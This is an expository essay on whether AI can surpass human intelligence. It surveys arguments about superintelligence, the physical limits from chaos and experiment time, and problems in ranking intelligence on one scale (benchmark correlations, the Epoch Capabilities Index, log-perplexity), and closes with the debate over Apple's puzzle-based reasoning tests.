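Human science is the nearest thing to a test of what extra minds achieve. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. The count was the commenter's own, and the data were not online. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, blamed the increasing difficulty of the problems. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel prize, but within a few years publishable experiments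 had become "insanely hard". Copies of a single program would avoid some of the organisational problems, because they could share goals and exchange memories. But if the difficulty of the problems explains the decline, it would slow the copies down too.

A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is a single system that thinks no faster than they do. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would not work out algebra if it had more members, and probably not if its members thought faster either.

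Specialised circuits may explain part of such a gap. People see without effort, although seeing takes a massive amount of computation, because their brains have circuits dedicated to vision. A machine might have equivalent circuits for engineering or business strategy. Sotala describes a "codic cortex", proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would handle computer code as the visual cortex handles scenes. Just as people immediately see that a blue object is blue under yellow or red light, a machine with a codic cortex would immediately recognise that two differently written programs carry out the same calculation.

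Each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a qualitatively smarter one, and a large enough collective could also design one. Bostrom therefore thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can handle by itself, but have the same "indirect reach", which includes what each could do by creating the others.

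### Who holds the view now

Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that machines have already reached the human level, but did not claim that machines have passed it. As Erika Johnson reports for their university, they sort the evidence into three tiers and hold that leading language models meet the first two. The first tier is adequate conversation and basic literacy, roughly what a Turing test checks. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

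Their case depends on not requiring a machine to know everything, master every task or avoid all mistakes, because no individual person does. They answer the complaint that models invent facts by saying that people have false memories, and the complaint that models lack bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen writes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too".

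In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the San Diego group mistakes high test scores for flexible competence and has weakened the original meaning of AGI. Developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on material much like them. Similar behaviour can also come from different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody credits them with abstract reasoning. The three researchers also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising benchmark scores can't establish general intelligence, because existing benchmarks test only part of what it requires.

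The productivity figure is weak evidence, since it also reflects how fast firms adopt a tool and how much of their work it suits. The pigeon comparison shows that skill at one task may not extend far beyond it, but the solution is to test other skills, which the San Diego researchers say they did. A better objection comes from an experiment on judging news sources. Models often gave the same final ratings as people, but they stayed confident when the evidence was thin or the input itself indicated uncertainty, while people often held back. This difference would matter in any job where someone has to know when not to answer.

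Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has said for more than a decade that AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In January 2026, Hassabis gave similar odds for AGI by the end of the decade. Both forecasts are about AI matching human intelligence, so they support the claim that AI will surpass it only when combined with the other arguments in this section.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in a November 2026 essay on X, which *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes. He argued that models are already intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school mathematics contest. Wang argues that these problems require more intellectual ability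 than most engineers or business people use at work. Since models still could not do those jobs, he concludes that they lacked context and practical knowledge rather than intelligence. Two years of work on those weaknesses brought large advances in coding and cybersecurity. He expects the same in research, because he considers AI research far less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem that an Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved with an AI model's help.

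Wang ranks problems by how difficult people find them. That ranking has misled researchers before, when they expected a chess program to need most of human reason. Mathematics also suits the way developers train models, because a computer can often check an answer at once. No comparable check exists for a company's strategy or a diplomat's judgement. Wang's distinction between intelligence and know-how is also debatable, because a model that needed two years of engineering to acquire the know-how for a job was short of intelligence as Chollet defines it, which is how efficiently a system learns.

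Hassabis, Legg and Wang all help run companies that sell AI, and a forecast of imminent superintelligence attracts investors and staff. A warning can also be good for business. Wang urged the industry to leave its "default path", and a day later, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months and for its leading part in an industry safety accord. These interests are a reason to check the claims against independent evidence, but they don't make the claims false. The San Diego authors, by contrast, work at a university.

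### Problems that intelligence may not solve

Some problems are too hard for any computer, however intelligent its program. A foundation choosing among projects under many conflicting conditions can face such a problem. Without a shortcut, each extra project doubles the number of combinations to search, and the same doubling makes some planning problems unmanageable. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more projects in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is about a million.

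People face the same difficulty and compute far more slowly, so the difficulty is no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. Regularities can also shorten the search, as they can in planning. For example, a foundation might find that most of its conditions affect only two or three projects each, and could then break the search into small pieces. Finding such regularities takes intellectual work, so a better mind would have an advantage.

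Physical experiments are a more serious obstacle, and Wang's own list of gaps includes them. Cells take time to divide, and faster analysis can't shorten the five years a trial spends following patients. Amdahl's law applies here too, because only the thinking speeds up. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those are spent waiting for laboratories and patients, instant thought would cut the total to six years, making the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

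A superintelligence could still do better than that figure, because better thinking can reduce the time spent waiting. It might choose more informative experiments, run a hundred at once, or drop a hopeless drug before the trial begins. The size of the gain would depend on the field. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a programmer can often test an idea in minutes, so gains in mathematics and programming could arrive long before comparable ones in medicine.

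Chaos limits how well even a superintelligence could predict some systems. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people at virtually everything. Its standard example is weather. After about ten days, historical averages for the place and season predict the weather better than a detailed simulation does.

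Assume that errors in a forecast grow tenfold every five days, which is roughly the rate that simulations of mid-latitude weather suggest. If the initial error is $e$ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$, the forecast lasts

$$T = 5 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{E}{e}\right) \text{ days.}$$

A ten-day forecast therefore starts with an error one hundredth of the tolerable size. Measuring ten times more precisely reduces $e$ to one thousandth of the tolerable size and adds five days to the forecast. Each further tenfold improvement adds another five days.

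| Precision compared with today | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 days |
| 10 times | 15 days |
| 100 times | 20 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 days |
| $10^{71}$ times | 1 year |

No instrument could achieve the precision in the last row. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Greater intelligence could improve the instruments and the simulation, but the forecast range would still grow only with the logarithm of the measurement precision.

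Prediction reaches its limit even sooner in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become as wide as the disk. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect precision at the atomic scale, so measuring the ball's position more precisely would not help for long.

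Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably also makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That would make people harder to manipulate over long periods. It might also make simulating a brain far harder, since a simplified model of a chaotic neuron could leave out details that later matter. This weakens one of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise, but developers now train networks instead of copying brains, so they don't need an accurate model of neurons. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that whether chaos affects the brain as a whole is partly an open question.

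There are several ways to deal with an unpredictable system. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that people can control some systems they can't predict. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration holds it upright. In an online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter suggests asking a machine for plans that don't depend on predicting such systems. For example, a farmer who can't know next month's weather can still install irrigation. The statistics of events are also often predictable even when single events aren't, which is why climate records predict the weather better than a simulation does beyond ten days.

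A ceiling on one task is also weak evidence of how close people are to the ceiling on another. Heninger and Johnson accept that there is undoubtedly ample room to outperform people on many tasks. Noughts and crosses leaves no room because people already play it almost perfectly, and forecasting one day's weather a year ahead leaves little because nobody can do it well. Neither limit applies to proving theorems, designing engines or finding faults in software. Even in weather forecasting, the machines that reach the ceiling are already far better than unaided people, who could not come close to producing a ten-day forecast.

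The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that fewer limits make a more capable mind. The fifth depends on what people choose to do, and the second and third largely describe brains and computers. The first is still in dispute, but the existence of brains shows that matter can support human intelligence. No comparable example shows how much more intelligent a larger, faster or better connected mind would be. Bostrom relies on the comparison between humans and other apes, where modest changes to the brain's size and wiring had enormous consequences. But part of that difference comes from language and schooling, which let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of good design and shared knowledge than for the value of size alone.

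How strong the fourth premise must be depends on the conclusion. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense exceeds people by a wide margin in virtually every domain, so it requires large gains almost everywhere, and waiting times and chaos could prevent them in some fields. Surpassing people across much of science, engineering and office work requires less. That would be blocked only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which would also leave little for human science to discover.

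## Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale

The phrase "surpass human intelligence" suggests a single threshold, which exists only if intelligence comes in amounts, so that someone with enough information could rank any two minds. Some philosophers deny that intelligence works this way. They expect AI to be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others at the same time, and they doubt that the question of whether the machine or the person is more intelligent overall has a definite answer.

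### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Schneider describes savant systems in *The Global Brain Argument*, a forthcoming paper that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote and extend. She separates two meanings of AGI. In the strict sense, a system has AGI if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. In the looser sense, it only has to combine information from different subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. She thinks chatbots are moving towards the looser kind. But they already do some things far better than people, so developers would have to make them worse before they could meet the strict standard. They also struggle with tasks that adults find very basic, such as counting. (One of her examples is Llama 2, a model from 2023, and particular failures like this can disappear within a year or two.)

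Schneider's practical worry is that superintelligence may catch people off guard. Many expect AI to move from narrow systems to a humanlike machine and then to superintelligence, so they are waiting for the humanlike machine as a warning sign. They would get no such warning if AI skipped that stage.

Her point is compatible with a single scale. A machine could have the same total intelligence as a person but a different mix of strengths, just as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain on different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a definite summit or a three-quarter mark. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. Nobody has a correct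 list of them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call humanlike intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Both words describe how similar a mind is to ours, not how good it is. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate, as we do. AI has no such needs, runs on different hardware and learns in a different way, so they expect its abilities to follow an unfamiliar pattern. Even within one subject, it might produce insights beyond any person's reach and still make mistakes that few people would. They think people will probably remain better than AI at some things for as long as human and AI architectures differ.

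The last prediction, that people will stay ahead at some tasks, is weaker than the rest. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person doing sums, yet people have kept no advantage at any kind of long multiplication. A different mechanism is a good reason to expect a different pattern of errors, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead at any particular task.

### How the weights decide the ranking

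To measure intelligence with one number, a tester has to choose tasks, score each one, decide how much each counts and add up the results. Suppose a machine scores 100, 100 and 10 on three tasks, and a person scores 60, 60 and 90. If the first two tasks count equally, the machine gets the higher total only when the third counts for less than a third of the weight.

| Weight of the third task | Machine | Person |
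|---|---|---|
| One third (equal weights) | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 63 |

If the third task has weight $w$, the machine's total is $100 - 90w$ and the person's is $60 + 30w$. The machine is ahead when $w$ is below one third and behind when it is above, and the scores don't determine $w$.

The tester's other choices matter just as much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a scoring rule that gives a low total to any system that is incompetent at something important. One such rule multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The machine then gets 46 and the person 69, although the tasks still count equally. Dividing the tasks differently also changes the result. If the tester splits the first task into two, say algebra and geometry, and the machine and the person each score the same on both halves as they did on the whole, equal weights give the machine 77.5 and the person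 67.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that produces a precise score, another that is about equally plausible will produce a very different one.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence weights success in different environments, but nobody can calculate the weights exactly. It also gives more weight to simpler environments, and few people care most about success in those. Basing the weights on human concerns instead makes the measure anthropocentric. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a dolphin could just as fairly complain that people can't communicate by echolocation.

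A specific purpose can justify a particular way of weighting tasks. A firm that wants to know whether a machine could replace its accountants can weight each task by the time accountants spend on it. The resulting score measures how useful the machine would be to that firm, and a hospital would need different weights. The lack of a weighting that is right for every purpose is therefore much less of a problem for claims about a particular job than for claims about intelligence in general.

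The weights also matter only when each side is ahead at something. If the machine's third score rose from 10 to 95, the machine would beat the person under every weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a lead in nearly every area, so it doesn't depend on a single scale. Comparisons can be clear even without such a broad lead. No formula ranks everybody's health, but an athlete is plainly healthier than a patient in intensive care. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument rules out a precise ranking only when both sides have large advantages, which is the situation they expect to last.

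### What one error or one high score can prove

This view of intelligence also affects how to interpret tests. Researchers can change a photograph too slightly for people to notice and still cause an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, to label it wrongly. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs had not learned the real concepts but had built a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with nothing behind it. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. The errors therefore came from a way of sorting pictures that differs from ours but also works well on ordinary photographs.

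Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle only reveals a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and we don't take optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence. A single scale, however, would rank the program below a small child because of this mistake.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go together with other abilities, so a short test can provide evidence of abilities it doesn't measure. Psychologists observed that connection in humans, and it may not hold for machines. A model with an excellent score might still be unable to run a kitchen or notice that a customer is upset.

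This rule applies to isolated results. A program that fails whenever someone rewords a problem has a more serious weakness than a blind spot, because its failures share a cause that concerns reasoning itself. A single error can also rule a machine out of a job in which one mistake could kill somebody, even if its general ability is high. A hundred good results on very different tasks are much better evidence of breadth than one good result.

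### Correlations among benchmark scores

The best evidence for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in schoolchildren's results in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which he called *g*. Researchers now study language models with methods that grew out of his work.

Principal component analysis is one such method. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, usually rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, called the first component. With ten benchmarks and many models, this sum would capture all of the variation if the benchmarks always rose and fell together, but only about a tenth of it if they were unrelated.

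Most studies of language models find something much closer to the second case. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, on ten benchmarks and 156 models, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 79.4% for recent frontier models. That component's eigenvalue, a measure of its size, was 9.53, while random data would rarely give more than 1.79. No other component was distinguishable from chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66%.

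These figures depend on which tests the researchers include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models, so that number could easily change. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own strong result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing. If every test is a written exam, the common factor may mostly reflect skill at taking them.

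A 2023 study led by Burnell found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas Ilić found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to a lack of tests that cover most aspects of machine intelligence. It points out that psychologists spent decades assembling such tests for humans, and that machines may need a different set.

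### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses this common pattern to combine many benchmarks into what it calls a single "general capability" scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is meant to compare models that never took the same useful test. For example, a benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 may be so easy for models from 2026 that nearly all of them get full marks.

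School examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch borrows their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

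Epoch knows none of these quantities in advance, so a program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain the whole table of scores. An old model that took only an easy test can be compared with a new model that took only a hard one if a third model took both. The program uses only the scores, not release dates or amounts of computing power. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near the bottom or top of a test gives little information. For each remaining model, the program estimates a range of plausible capabilities, and Epoch publishes the average.

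The units of Epoch's index are a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set two fixed points for temperature. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't "15% more intelligent" than one at 130. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Any graph of intelligence growing exponentially has the same problem, because its vertical axis needs equal units.

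The index is also based on the assumption that one number is enough to summarize a model's capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, states this assumption and acknowledges that no single number can describe capabilities fully. The method would give every model a number even if abilities in coding, vision and mathematics were unrelated. The evidence for one main dimension is that the number predicts individual benchmark scores well.

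Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis on the same data to find what a single score leaves out. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like general capability. The share may be lower because the tests were so varied, covering video, computer use and a factory-building game as well as exams. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from similar cases.

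A second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst named it "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The pattern fitted Anthropic's focus at the time on agents that write code.

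This small second component is evidence about why the first is so large. In what Epoch calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In what it calls a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

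In a contingent world, skills would have little in common. Progress could still be broad, but only for as long as developers kept spending on each new skill, which would support the budget argument for specialisation. Testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained them for would be a good way to tell which world we are in, but such a test is hard to design because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data.

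### Log-perplexity as a measure of intelligence

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring intelligence by how well a system predicts, which doesn't require a list of tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training one large predictor and that other techniques put this intelligence to use. A better predictor should therefore be more intelligent. He wants developers to publish how well their systems predict and to base common limits partly on the results.

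The measure is the average error from pretraining, log-perplexity. For a text of $t$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, is $e^L$. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

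Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, because prediction and compression are two forms of the same task. If a model's error on a token is two bits, a program can use the model to store that token in about two bits. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller, and to predict well a model has to learn the regularities in the text. In computer code, for example, the next line may depend on what a function is supposed to do, so a model that can infer the function's purpose will predict the line better than one that has learned only the language's grammar.

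*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with particular loss values. The table adds the corresponding perplexities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

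| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 makes productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | New abilities appear in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model begins to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 typically assigns the actual text a probability about $e^{15}$, or three million, times as high as a model at 0.91 does. Many tokens in code, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are also easy to predict, so later improvements have to come largely from the hard ones.

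Even so, the table describes what happened in one company's models, and it can't yet be used to predict a model's skills from its log-perplexity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have foreseen that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

The most serious objection is that the measure leaves out everything after pretraining. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that it misses "at least half the picture". He notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, and GPT-5.2 can solve many problems that GPT-4 couldn't. A scale that rates them almost equally doesn't measure what most people mean by intelligence. According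 to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the gap for models whose weights anyone can download. He compared reasoning models whose base models were equally good at prediction. Their Epoch scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The figure barely changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, roughly half of the recent progress in Epoch scores doesn't show up in perplexity, though these are the two best-known candidates for a single scale of machine intelligence.

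Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable either, an objection PYMNTS attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. Developers use different test data and different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total error of 500 bits. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average errors are 2 and 2.5 bits per token, though both average 0.5 bits per character. Laboratories could agree to measure error per character on a common text, so this objection is easier to meet than the one about later training.

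Tokenisers may even distort OpenAI's own series. The company switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change. The new tokeniser's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, which would explain part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4.

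The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. A small sample of one company's code could be misleading. If newer models had trained on more code in the same style, for instance, they would predict this sample better without being more intelligent in general. Results from other laboratories, or from a second body of text, would help to settle whether Ord is right.

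The steps on the scale are also uneven. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so the error can't fall to zero. Nobody knows how low it can go, but if the minimum were 0.6, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in error to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

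### What correlations among models leave open

Suppose a company releases five machines and tests each on the three tasks from the weighting example. From oldest to newest, they score 20, 20 and 2; 40, 40 and 4; 60, 60 and 6; 80, 80 and 8; and 100, 100 and 10. Scores on the three tasks are perfectly correlated, so one number determines all three of a machine's scores, and the first component would capture 100% of the variation.

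The person who scores 60, 60 and 90 can't be placed in this series. The middle machine equals her on two tasks but scores 84 points lower on the third. Whether the newest machine surpasses her overall still depends on the weight of the third task. A dominant factor among machines therefore ranks machines well, but it doesn't put people on the same scale.

A correlation found in one group may not hold in another. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and running speed rise together because both improve with age, but speed does not indicate vocabulary in other species. Newer language models have more computing power, more data and better training methods, which improve many scores at once, much as age does in children. People acquire their abilities differently. Most adults find ARC-style visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while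 many models have shown the opposite pattern.

Given these correlations, a model far ahead of another on Epoch's index will probably also beat it on a similar new benchmark. The correlations also count against an extreme form of the specialised forecast, in which each gain in one skill would make a model worse at its others. However, they don't show that weak abilities will catch up. In the imaginary series, the third score rises with every release but only a tenth as fast as the others, and a forecaster who looked only at the common factor would miss this. The weakest abilities need separate tests, given to both models and people. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting results for ten faculties separately, which would keep weak scores visible.

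Log-perplexity also compares models only with each other. People don't assign a probability to every possible next token, so there is no natural human score to compare with 0.76. Even if experimenters extracted one, it would mainly measure how well people guess tokens, which is a poor guide to how well they write programs. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pachocki describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" and stresses that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable on one scale.

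Even without a single scale, one can argue that machines will surpass humans, but only by specifying the ability. A machine could surpass every mathematician at proving theorems years before it matches an ordinary adult at recognising when it doesn't know something. Until either humans or machines are ahead at nearly everything, there is no single date on which AI surpasses human intelligence.

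## Whether language models can reason about unfamiliar problems

Outsiders can't easily check whether a model can solve problems unlike those in its training, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. To test this, some researchers make a familiar puzzle steadily harder until the model fails, while others invent puzzles that no model can have seen. Sceptics got their best evidence from the harder puzzles in 2025, and their opponents got theirs from the new puzzles in 2026.

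### The sceptics' case

LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubt that language models reason in this sense. They think a model stores a vast number of patterns from its training data and recombines them, so it does well when a new question resembles old ones but can fail badly when the resemblance is only superficial.

Marcus described a simple case in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A small neural network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. A person would conclude that the rule is "repeat what you see". Given 1111, the network output 1110, because training had only pushed its last digit towards 0. The rule it learned fitted every training example but failed on a number ending in 1. Today's models copy numbers easily, but Marcus thinks they have the same weakness on a larger scale.

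*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a 2021 talk in which Mitchell gave her reasons. She rejects the idea that progress on narrow tasks is automatically progress towards general intelligence. She also warns against describing programs with human words, since someone who says that a program is "reading" may start to believe that it reads as people do. (Calling a chain of thought "thinking", as is usual, carries the same risk.) She tentatively suggests that intelligence requires a model of oneself and one's surroundings that can be run forward to make predictions, the ability to act on the world, and the ability to apply a lesson from one case to others that are truly alike. Children develop all this by handling things and copying other people, and she doubts that a program can extract common sense from data alone.

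LeCun likewise thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. For example, few writers mention that a cup's handle moves when the cup does. He and others also point to the amount of data models need. A model trained on ten trillion words has processed as much text as 15,000 people would read in sixty years at two hours a day. If models need that many examples, the sceptics argue, they should struggle wherever examples are rare, and more of the same training will eventually stop improving them. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn from sight and touch and inherit a brain shaped by evolution, but a child still learns a language from far fewer words.

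Recombining patterns can be part of reasoning, however. A mathematician who proves a new theorem mostly combines steps that other people invented. The sceptics must therefore mean either that models can't find the right combination unless they have seen something close to it, or that they can no longer apply it when a problem is larger than the examples they have seen, and both claims can be tested.

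### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known test came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and whose solutions a program could check move by move. They chose four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with the help of a spare peg. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
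- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and the two colours have to swap sides without moving backwards.
- **River Crossing:** pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

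The main comparison paired models that had the same underlying network, with only one in each pair writing a long chain of thought. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the ordinary V3. The researchers also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

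On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better because of their long chains of thought. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at slightly larger puzzle sizes.

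Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles got harder, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although the models had most of their token allowance left. The drop was clearest in o3-mini.

Another result is harder for defenders of the models to explain. The researchers put the full solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They also saw no real improvement when they repeated this with Checker Jumping, whose method is less famous.

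Claude 3.7 Sonnet also almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains many worked solutions to Tower of Hanoi and few to River Crossing. If so, the model's success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how hard it was, as the sceptics would predict.

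### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published within days, credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple's researchers had raised the number of pairs to six and beyond while keeping the boat at three seats, which is enough for at most five pairs. A model that recognised these puzzles as impossible would still have scored zero on them.

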